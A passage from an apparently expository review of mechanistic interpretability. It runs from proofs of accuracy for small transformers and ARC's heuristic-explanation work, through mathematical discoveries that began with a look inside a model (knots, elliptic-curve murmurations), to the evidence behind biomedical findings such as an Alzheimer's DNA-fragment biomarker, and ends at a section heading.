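Other networks learn to add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. A standard one used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had fixed attention weights. Transformers can use attention to multiply quantities that depend on the input, as step 2 requires, but with fixed weights this network could only average the two points at that stage:

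midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, rather like identifying a slice of pizza. Its scores are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The absolute value is easy for a network to compute, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

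These scores peak at the same answer as the Clock's, but they shrink when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the extra factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 1 + 4. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. The network compensates by using several circles. When the researchers kept only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got 100%.

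A network that begins by averaging the two numbers' points responds in the same way to a small change in either point, whereas one that multiplies generally doesn't. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 for the Pizza network, which averages, and 0.33 for the Clock network, which multiplies.

When the researchers isolated a circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, although the network wasn't using it. So a formula can account for most of a network's behaviour without correctly describing how the network works.

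*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining the groups singles out the right one. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which of the two methods it uses.

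### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

The proof relies on a program called a verifier. It takes the network's parameters θ and an explanation E, and returns a number V that can't be higher than the true accuracy:

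V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy(θ)

The verifier's lower bound on the network's accuracy has to hold even if the explanation is false. A verifier that always returns zero meets this requirement but is useless, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. A good explanation should let a verifier get close to the true accuracy with much less computation. The explanation can come from any method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

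Gross and colleagues tried to prove an explanation correct for one-layer transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They used ordinary interpretability methods to find that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so if the two largest numbers are 31 and 30 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets about 77% of the attention.

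There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 such networks and wrote 102 different proof strategies. These are the averages for three of them:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Also use the details of how attention works | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

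The second proof works because attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on every simpler input made from a sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other of its numbers, it must be right on the whole sequence. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The third proof takes even less computation, but it has to treat parts of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes f(x, y) and another contributes g(y, z). Adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives a valid lower bound on the sum, but this bound can be too low because f and g may reach their lowest values at different values of y. The researchers raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% by first separating out the average effect of y.

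The bounds also reflected how well the explanation fitted each network. Part of the explanation is that a single pattern, the size of each number, determines attention. Among proofs that needed similar amounts of computation, the bounds tended to be higher for networks in which this pattern was more dominant.

### A dispute over group multiplication

Wu and colleagues applied the same method to a disagreement about networks that learn to combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The networks receive two rearrangements, x and y, and must return the combined one, x⋆y.

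Addition modulo p is also a group, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to other groups. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each rearrangement x by a matrix ρ(x), chosen so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(x⋆y). It then scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x⋆y⋆z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace is largest when z = x⋆y. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

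In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued that it works with sets called cosets. One such set contains every rearrangement that moves object 1 to place 3. Whether the combined rearrangement belongs to this set depends only on where the first rearrangement puts object 1 and which place holds the object that the second one moves to place 3. If these two places differ, a neuron can raise the scores of all the answers outside the set.

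Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with interventions. However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the same interventions on a network that the account couldn't describe and got results in the same direction. The interventions' success was therefore weak evidence for the account, though their failure could have counted against it.

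Wu and colleagues found that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices ρ(x) shuffle a fixed set of vectors, in the same way that turning a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors b and b′ from this set, and adds to the score of z

−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

where a is a vector that all these neurons share. In the simplest case for five objects, the set contains five vectors, so there are 25 pairs. The sum over all pairs depends only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which is the rearrangement that changes nothing exactly when z = x⋆y. The network therefore treats every question in the same way.

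This also explained why networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The less common family shuffles at least ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier with four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because it treats every question alike, one input is enough.
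3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

They ran it on 100 networks and compared it with a verifier based on cosets. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. The coset verifier guaranteed 0% for every network. The verifier for the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half.

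The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks actually didn't fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied from pair to pair, and in others some pairs were missing. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions alone could not have shown which networks the unified account fails to explain. The proof itself establishes only a network's accuracy. It supports the explanation because the verifier can give a high bound with so little computation only if the real network is close to the idealised one. A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high bound is for one, and Wu and colleagues accept that their coset verifier may have given lower bounds than necessary.

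### Why small errors weaken the bound

A verifier has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by up to 0.01. Their total could reach 1 if they all push the score in the same direction, but would typically be about 0.1 if their signs were random. The verifier can't use the smaller figure unless someone proves that the effects mostly cancel out.

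Errors can also grow from one layer to the next. If a layer can enlarge differences in its input by a factor of up to K, and describing that layer adds a new error of up to δ, then the total error after layer l satisfies

eₗ ≤ K·eₗ₋₁ + δ

With K = 3 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error after successive layers is 0.01, 0.04, 0.13, 0.40 and 1.21. If the right answer leads by 1, this limit is too large to guarantee it by the fifth layer, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

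Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with only one layer. They simplified each of three matrices that together determine attention. The actual error in their product was small, but the worst-case limit on that error was orders of magnitude larger and made the accuracy bound trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Better tools for finding features might reduce the errors. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one list of features. The method gave a useful guarantee for parts of single layers, but not for a whole language model. Much of the error arose because several features affected the same neuron. The strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total effect on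 a typical neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 80%, but also increased the reconstruction error by 20%.

### Counting surprises

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, no longer requires a guarantee. It looks for heuristic explanations, which use a network's parameters to estimate what it does and treat unexplained effects as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the example of 100 small effects, such an estimate would allow for an error of about 0.1 instead of 1. The estimate can be wrong, but it can still be useful when the worst case is bad.

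Without a proof, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, consider a program with n yes-or-no inputs that always answers yes. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs proves this, but doesn't explain why the program answers yes in each case.

ARC's measure, surprise accounting, puts a number on this. If something had a probability q of happening, then learning that it did happen costs log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads costs 1 bit. The total for an explanation is

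total surprise = surprise in the explanation's own checks + surprise that remains in the result

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, works through an example with ten parameters. The network reads two numbers and has to say which is the second largest, meaning the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. For inputs x₀ and x₁, its output can be written as a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions. The explanation costs:

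- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four of the regions
- 22 bits for finding that a₀ and a₁ agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two

This adds up to 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But ARC didn't measure the amount of optimisation, so "full understanding" is a judgement, not a proven result.

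The analysis also showed how to build a perfect version by hand. Its two neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and whichever is positive gives the answer.

The method becomes difficult even for small networks. The largest network that ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers. For a 432-parameter network that finds the second largest of ten numbers, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons do, several of which track the largest number so far with one number left out. But the researchers couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

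### Estimating without running the network

In 2025 ARC adopted the more practical goal of outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. Random sampling is the usual way to estimate a network's average output, and it involves running the network on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network's structure, some method of reasoning from the parameters can always estimate this average at least as well with the same amount of computation.

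A single neuron shows why this might work. If its input z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Estimating that average by sampling with a typical error of 1% would take about 21,000 samples.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, extends this to whole networks. The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations. It did especially well on rare outputs, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much computation as N samples. The N samples themselves would probably include no output that rare.

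However, these networks had random parameters and hadn't learned anything. Training can create patterns that the method doesn't track, and ARC describes extending it to trained networks as much harder. So the result solves part of the problem of accumulating errors, but only for networks with no learned structure to explain. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the method, also on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

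### How large a network can researchers verify?

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, handled a much larger network by trying to prove much less about it. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani started from a network the size of GPT-2 small, simplified some of its components, replaced some attention heads with short programs and adjusted how the rest of the network used their output. Somani then used software to prove several properties of a three-connection circuit for 1,280 specified prompts, including that it chooses the correct mark for every one of them.

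The proof also covers small disturbances. If the right answer leads by m, and each of the final activations changes by at most ε, the answer can't change as long as

m > ε × |u − v|₁

where u and v are the lists of weights that produce the two scores and |u − v|₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them. The condition held for all the prompts with ε = 0.01.

Somani says this verifies a rebuilt network, not the original one. An attempt to isolate a similar circuit for choosing brackets gave an exact result only if it kept all 144 attention heads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes another limited approach, extending a finding about attention on one input to all inputs within a small range around it.

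| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second largest of three numbers (ARC) | 32 | "More-or-less" full understanding |
| Second largest of ten numbers (ARC) | 432 | Partial understanding, with no competitive estimate of accuracy |
| Largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) | 8,320 | 95% accuracy guaranteed over all inputs |
| Quotation marks and brackets (Somani) | About 8,000 | Several properties proved for 128 inputs per task |
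| Quotation marks, rebuilt network (Somani) | About 124 million | Several properties proved for 1,280 prompts |

The sizes aren't directly comparable, because ARC's standard is much stricter than a bound on accuracy, and a proof about 1,280 prompts covers very little of what a language model can do. No one has produced a useful guarantee for the general behaviour of an unmodified language model.

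### A proof about the network is not a proof about the world

In all these examples, the right answers follow from a rule that people already know. Arithmetic determines the sum of any two numbers modulo 113, so a verifier can check the network's answer to every input. There is no such rule for proteins or patients. A verifier could prove that a COVID-19 classifier is right on at least 95% of a particular collection of X-rays, but if the collection had the same flaw as the training data, a network that relies on the letters at the edge of the image could pass.

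Proving how a network works wouldn't show that its predictions are correct. If someone proved that a network predicts orbits using Newton's law of gravity, the proof would be valid for every possible input, but the network would still get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong.

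## Which mathematical results began with a look inside a model?

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a pattern that a network predicts. The theorem then holds no matter how the network worked, so a fairly shallow look inside can be enough. In the best-known cases, mathematicians found which inputs mattered most to a model and worked out the rest themselves.

### From a network to a theorem about knots

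A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches without passing through itself. Some are algebraic, such as the signature σ, an integer that depends on how curves wind around each other when drawn on a surface whose edge is the knot. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, which is a kind of curved geometry, so the volume of that space and the lengths in it are also invariants.

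In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a connection between the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots. Using a dataset of about 2.7 million knots, they trained a small network to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant, from about a dozen geometric quantities. Its predictions were correct for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for guessing, and were never off by more than 2. This suggested a connection existed.

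To find out which quantities mattered, the researchers used attribution, measuring how strongly the network's error responded on average to small changes in each input. The error responded most to three numbers, and a new network given only these three was just as accurate. These numbers describe the thickest tube around the knot that doesn't overlap itself. In hyperbolic geometry, the surface of this tube is flat, so one can cut it open into a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, corresponds to going once along the knot. The other corresponds to going once around the tube, and a complex number μ gives its length and direction. The three numbers are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

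The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ)/|μ|²

Here K is the knot and Re means the real part. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle. It turned out to be close to twice the signature, as in these two examples:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

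A linear model that received only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy. The researchers conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The researchers found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had constructed specifically to disprove it.

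Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) show how to produce such counterexamples in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. They add q full twists to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction. For large q, the slope is roughly −9q and twice the signature is roughly −8q, so the difference grows with q while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

Twisting does shrink another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius inj(K). This is the largest radius at which a ball around any point outside the tube doesn't overlap itself. Including it gave a statement that the mathematicians could prove. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

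|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K)/inj(K)³

Their data show that c must be at least 0.234, and they suspect 0.3 is enough. A second theorem avoids the injectivity radius by correcting the slope for certain short loops.

The proof constructs a surface whose edge is the knot and whose complexity is at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland then gives a way to calculate the signature from this surface.

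The project went from a claim about prediction to a claim about knots without establishing how the network made its predictions. The slope predicts the signature as well as the network did, but this doesn't show that the network calculated the slope.

### How much did the network contribute?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argues that the researchers overstated the role of AI and that the popular press exaggerated it wildly. He divides the knot project into 11 steps and finds that machine learning played a part in only two, the prediction and the attribution. It contributed only the finding that three particular numbers largely predict the signature. People chose the original quantities, defined the slope, looked for counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since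 there were only a dozen inputs and millions of examples.

Davis didn't carry out such an analysis, but he is probably right that it could have worked. The real part of μ always has the same sign as the slope, so even a simple correlation with the signature might have drawn attention to it. But the data would have needed to include that sign. KnotInfo, a database of small knots, lists the real part of μ without it, which would have hidden much of the pattern. The network was still convenient, because nobody had to guess the form of the relationship first and training took at most a few hours on a single graphics processor.

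Davis accepts that machine learning played a much larger part in the project's other result, which concerns rearrangements of a list. For certain pairs of rearrangements, mathematicians can draw a graph of the rearrangements between them, where each link is a swap of two items. They can also calculate the pair's Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the mathematical theory of symmetry. A 40-year-old conjecture holds that the graph's shape alone determines the polynomial. The graphs can have up to 362,880 points, so people find it hard to see patterns in them.

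A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the graph with accuracies between 63% and 98%. When the researchers used only a part of the graph that earlier work had suggested, the accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%. Attribution showed that swaps involving the first or last item were unusually common in the parts of the graph that most influenced the network's predictions. The researchers hadn't expected this, and the network had never received the labels that identify the swaps. The pattern held across ten retrainings.

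This led the researchers to find a way to split the graph into two parts and to prove a formula that gives the polynomial from those parts. Finding this split requires the labels, so the theorem doesn't settle the old conjecture. The researchers conjectured that any split of the same general kind works and confirmed this for about 3 million graphs, but did not prove it.

Davis also asks how many ways of presenting the graph the team tried before finding a good one, because the answer would help readers judge how useful the method is.

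He also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition", because a mathematician who learns that a pattern holds in 78% of examples gains only advice about which conjectures to study, not an intuitive understanding of the pattern. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician on the project, later argued in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might be. The two largely agree about what the network did and differ mainly over whether to call it intuition.

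### Waves in elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank describes how many of these solutions consist of whole numbers or fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. There is no known method that is certain to find the rank of every curve, but it is easy to count a curve's solutions modulo a prime p. Mathematicians usually record the count as

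aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ

where Nₚ is the number of solutions modulo p plus an extra one "at infinity". For y² + y = x³ − x and p = 5, seven of the 25 possible pairs (x, y) are solutions, so N₅ = 8 and a₅ = −2. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured a relationship between the rank and these numbers. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo p, and therefore lower values of aₚ.

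In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple classifiers could predict the rank from the values of aₚ. *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression, which here multiplies aₚ for each of the first 1,000 primes by a weight and adds up the results. It distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% accuracy and rank 0 from rank 2 with over 99%. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), the researchers weren't sure why such classifiers worked so well, so Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out.

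The 2022 paper describes a principal component analysis of 8,600 curves with similar conductors. The conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, based on the primes at which the curve becomes singular. The first component separated the curves by rank, and its weights followed a smooth wave as p increased. The researchers then averaged aₚ over all the curves of each rank and saw two waves that roughly mirrored each other. They named these waves murmurations, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

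The same pattern appears in a small example from He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*. It covers conductors from 200 to 400 and counts curves with identical values of aₚ as one:

| Prime p | Average aₚ, even rank (256 curves) | Average aₚ, odd rank (190 curves) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.10 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 79 | −0.74 | −0.54 |
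| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

The odd-rank and even-rank averages cross as the prime p increases, although one might expect the odd-rank average to be lower for every prime, since almost all the odd-rank curves have rank 1 and most of the even-rank ones have rank 0. If one plots the averages against p divided by the conductor, the peaks and crossings stay in the same places for larger conductors. Andrew Sutherland confirmed the pattern with over a billion curves.

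The researchers found the pattern partly by luck. Their database listed curves by conductor, and the pattern almost disappears if the curves are sorted by the size of A and B instead. Experts usually rescale aₚ, but Pozdnyakov didn't, which made the waves easier to see.

### Theorems about related families

The first proof concerned modular forms, highly symmetric functions that have their own values of aₚ. Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, multiplied each value by the form's root number, which is 1 or −1, and found an exact formula for the average. For elliptic curves, the root number should be 1 if the rank is even and −1 if it is odd, so multiplying by it combines the two mirrored waves into one. In one case, which averages over forms whose conductors lie between X and 2X and aren't divisible by a square, the formula for y = p/X up to 1/4 is

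6.39√y − 11.35y

This rises to about 0.90 at y = 0.08 and then falls.

Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but these forms make up such a small share of the total that the theorem doesn't explain the original pattern. Other mathematicians have since proved similar results for other families, including Wang (2025) in *Murmurations of Hecke L-Functions of Imaginary Quadratic Fields*.

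For elliptic curves themselves, Cowan (2023) proposed an explanation in *Murmurations and explicit formulas* based on a standard formula from number theory, but had to ignore an error term that nobody understands. Sawin and Sutherland (2025) gave the first explicit formula in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*. They sorted curves by height, the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B², and made the waves visible again by averaging each curve over primes in a fixed range relative to its own conductor. Their formula fits curves with heights up to 2²⁸ well. The formula is still a conjecture, because they proved only a version that replaces primes with all whole numbers that have no small prime factors.

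*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) notes that this version differs from the original problem in several ways. The original problem orders curves by conductor. Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects for proving even a partial result with that ordering "grim", because mathematicians know almost nothing about the statistics of curves ordered this way.

### Was machine learning necessary?

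Mathematicians could have found murmurations without machine learning. The example above needs only 446 curves and some arithmetic, and experts at a 2023 workshop said that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have seen the pattern in their data from the 1950s. Logistic regression and principal component analysis are also standard statistical methods. But nobody had thought to plot these averages, and the classifiers' success gave the researchers a reason to look. It is unclear how directly the models led them to the averages. The 2026 paper presents the averages as the result of interpreting the models, but Quanta Magazine's account of Pozdnyakov trying them doesn't mention the component's weights.

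*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a half-joking "Birch Test", which requires a discovery by AI to be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. It concludes that no major conjecture has passed. Murmurations are non-trivial, since number theorists are still working on them, but their discovery was not automatic, because people chose how to represent the data and recognised that the pattern was new.

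A more powerful model might have made the discovery of murmurations less likely. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict rank from aₚ and used saliency curves to see which primes mattered. As reported by He and colleagues, such methods detect murmurations, but the results are dominated by Mestre–Nagao sums, weighted sums of aₚ that experts already used to estimate rank. Attribution identifies what is most useful for prediction, which may be something people already know.

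### When nobody can prove the result

The knot project had five stages: predict, attribute, conjecture, refute and prove. Biologists and doctors can carry out the first three in much the same way, but refuting and proving are harder for them.

A mathematician who doubts a conjecture about knots can construct a knot with as many twists as needed and calculate its signature exactly. A doctor who suspects that a pattern fails for a rare kind of patient has to find such patients, and the measurements will contain errors. The data may also contain unnoticed confounders, such as the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, which the image can reveal.

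Proof makes an even bigger difference, because a misleading attribution can waste a mathematician's time but can't make a false statement provable. When no proof is possible, researchers must rely on experiments, which test only some of the conditions in which the pattern might fail. Until those experiments are done, the model is part of the evidence, so it still matters whether the attribution was faithful and how many patterns the researchers tried.

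The original murmurations have support from a billion curves and from theorems about related families, but the first knot conjecture also agreed with several large datasets before the researchers constructed a counterexample.

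## Have findings read out of biological and medical models held up?

Laboratory experiments have confirmed a few of the findings read out of biological and medical models. Many others have passed tests only on more patient records, which can repeat the bias of the first records. Researchers have found less than they hoped in models of single cells. An Alzheimer's study from January 2026 went through several of the stages between a model and a medical claim, and it illustrates what each stage adds.

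### An Alzheimer's signal in the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes mostly cut it between the spools, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs long, the length wound around one spool plus a short link to the next. DNA also carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that affect which genes are active and whose pattern differs between cell types.

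The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a foundation model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, each representing a base or a methyl group. The company then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' representations of the DNA fragments in a person's blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

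In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire looked for the signals behind the classifier's predictions. Probes recovered methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' last layer. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and attribution to trace most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, although cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to detect tumours.

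The nine features are evidence about the classifier. To test whether fragment length carries information about the disease, the researchers built a much simpler model without the network. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap a nucleosome's core, which gave 2,478 candidates. They replaced each value with its rank among the regions in the same person, so a sample whose fragments were all slightly longer, perhaps because of how a laboratory handled it, would get the same ranks.

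With 2,478 measures and 81 people, many measures will separate patients from healthy people by chance. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept only the measures that the selection procedure chose in at least 90. They combined the remaining eleven in a logistic regression. Resampling removes measures that depend on a few unusual people, but ruling out an accidental pattern that runs through all 81 requires testing on new people.

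### What a test on 25 people allows

The new people were 25 members of another cohort, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). The main differences from the first group were their age, how doctors had diagnosed them, and any effects of sample collection and sequencing.

Goodfire measured accuracy by the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the aftershock study. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, and guessing would give 0.5.

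| Measures in the classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 pairs correctly. Moving one patient's score from the lowest of all to the highest would change 13 pairs and raise the AUROC by 0.08. The intervals are so wide because one person can change the result this much. The true value for fragment length could be 0.56, which would be useless in a clinic, or 0.95, which would be excellent. By a standard approximation, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side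 would take about 350 people.

The study is fair evidence that fragment length carries some signal in these two cohorts, since the interval for fragment length excludes 0.5 and the same selection procedure found almost nothing in methylation or cell types. It doesn't establish that fragment length is a better signal than methylation, because their intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79.

They also ran the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62), so it doesn't detect brain disease in general. But a classifier that had learned some peculiarity of how Oxford researchers recruited Alzheimer's patients would probably fail on Parkinson's patients too.

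Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or may correlate with a confounder. One possible confounder is the delay before a laboratory processes the blood, because white blood cells burst while a sample stands and release long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples tended to stand longer than other people's in both cohorts, a classifier could succeed in both without detecting anything about the brain. Using ranks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the extra DNA may not affect every region equally.

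Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way. In July 2026, its summary of the work for potential customers, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, still mentioned only one independent cohort. The same page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The original write-up makes a more modest claim, that interpretability is a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, and the evidence supports that claim much better.

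### 604,185 tests on hospital records

A study with far more patients can test many more features, but more tests can also produce more chance findings like those in the dead salmon study. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three foundation models' representations of abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital. The SAEs produced 4,285 features, with 343 from the scans, 3,315 from the reports and 627 from the laboratory results.

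The researchers tested each feature against 141 diseases that doctors first recorded between one and four years after the scan. That makes

4,285 × 141 = 604,185 tests

With the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of

0.05 / 604,185 ≈ 8.28 × 10⁻⁸

and 4,463 associations passed it, involving 397 features. The strength of each is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the disease rise when the feature's activation rises by one standard deviation. A feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and the swollen veins it causes had an odds ratio of 2.45 for liver cancer.

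The researchers then applied the same SAEs, unchanged, to three further groups:

| Group | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital outside Stanford | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

The community hospital probably did better than Stanford itself because it had almost five times as many patients, which makes weak associations easier to confirm. The Mayo figure excludes the laboratory features because fewer than a third of the scans there had any laboratory results. The standard for replication was also lower than for discovery and allowed about 5% of the accepted associations to be false.

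A failed replication doesn't always mean the original finding was wrong. A feature for metastatic cancer predicted 32 later diagnoses at Stanford, of which 26 replicated at the community hospital and none at Mayo. Holland and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hospitals code diagnoses. Some successful replications may also be doubtful. The analysis treated every scan as independent, although Mayo patients had 2.3 scans each on average. Two scans of one patient carry less information than scans of two patients, so the p-values are probably too small.

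### Why replication doesn't show cause

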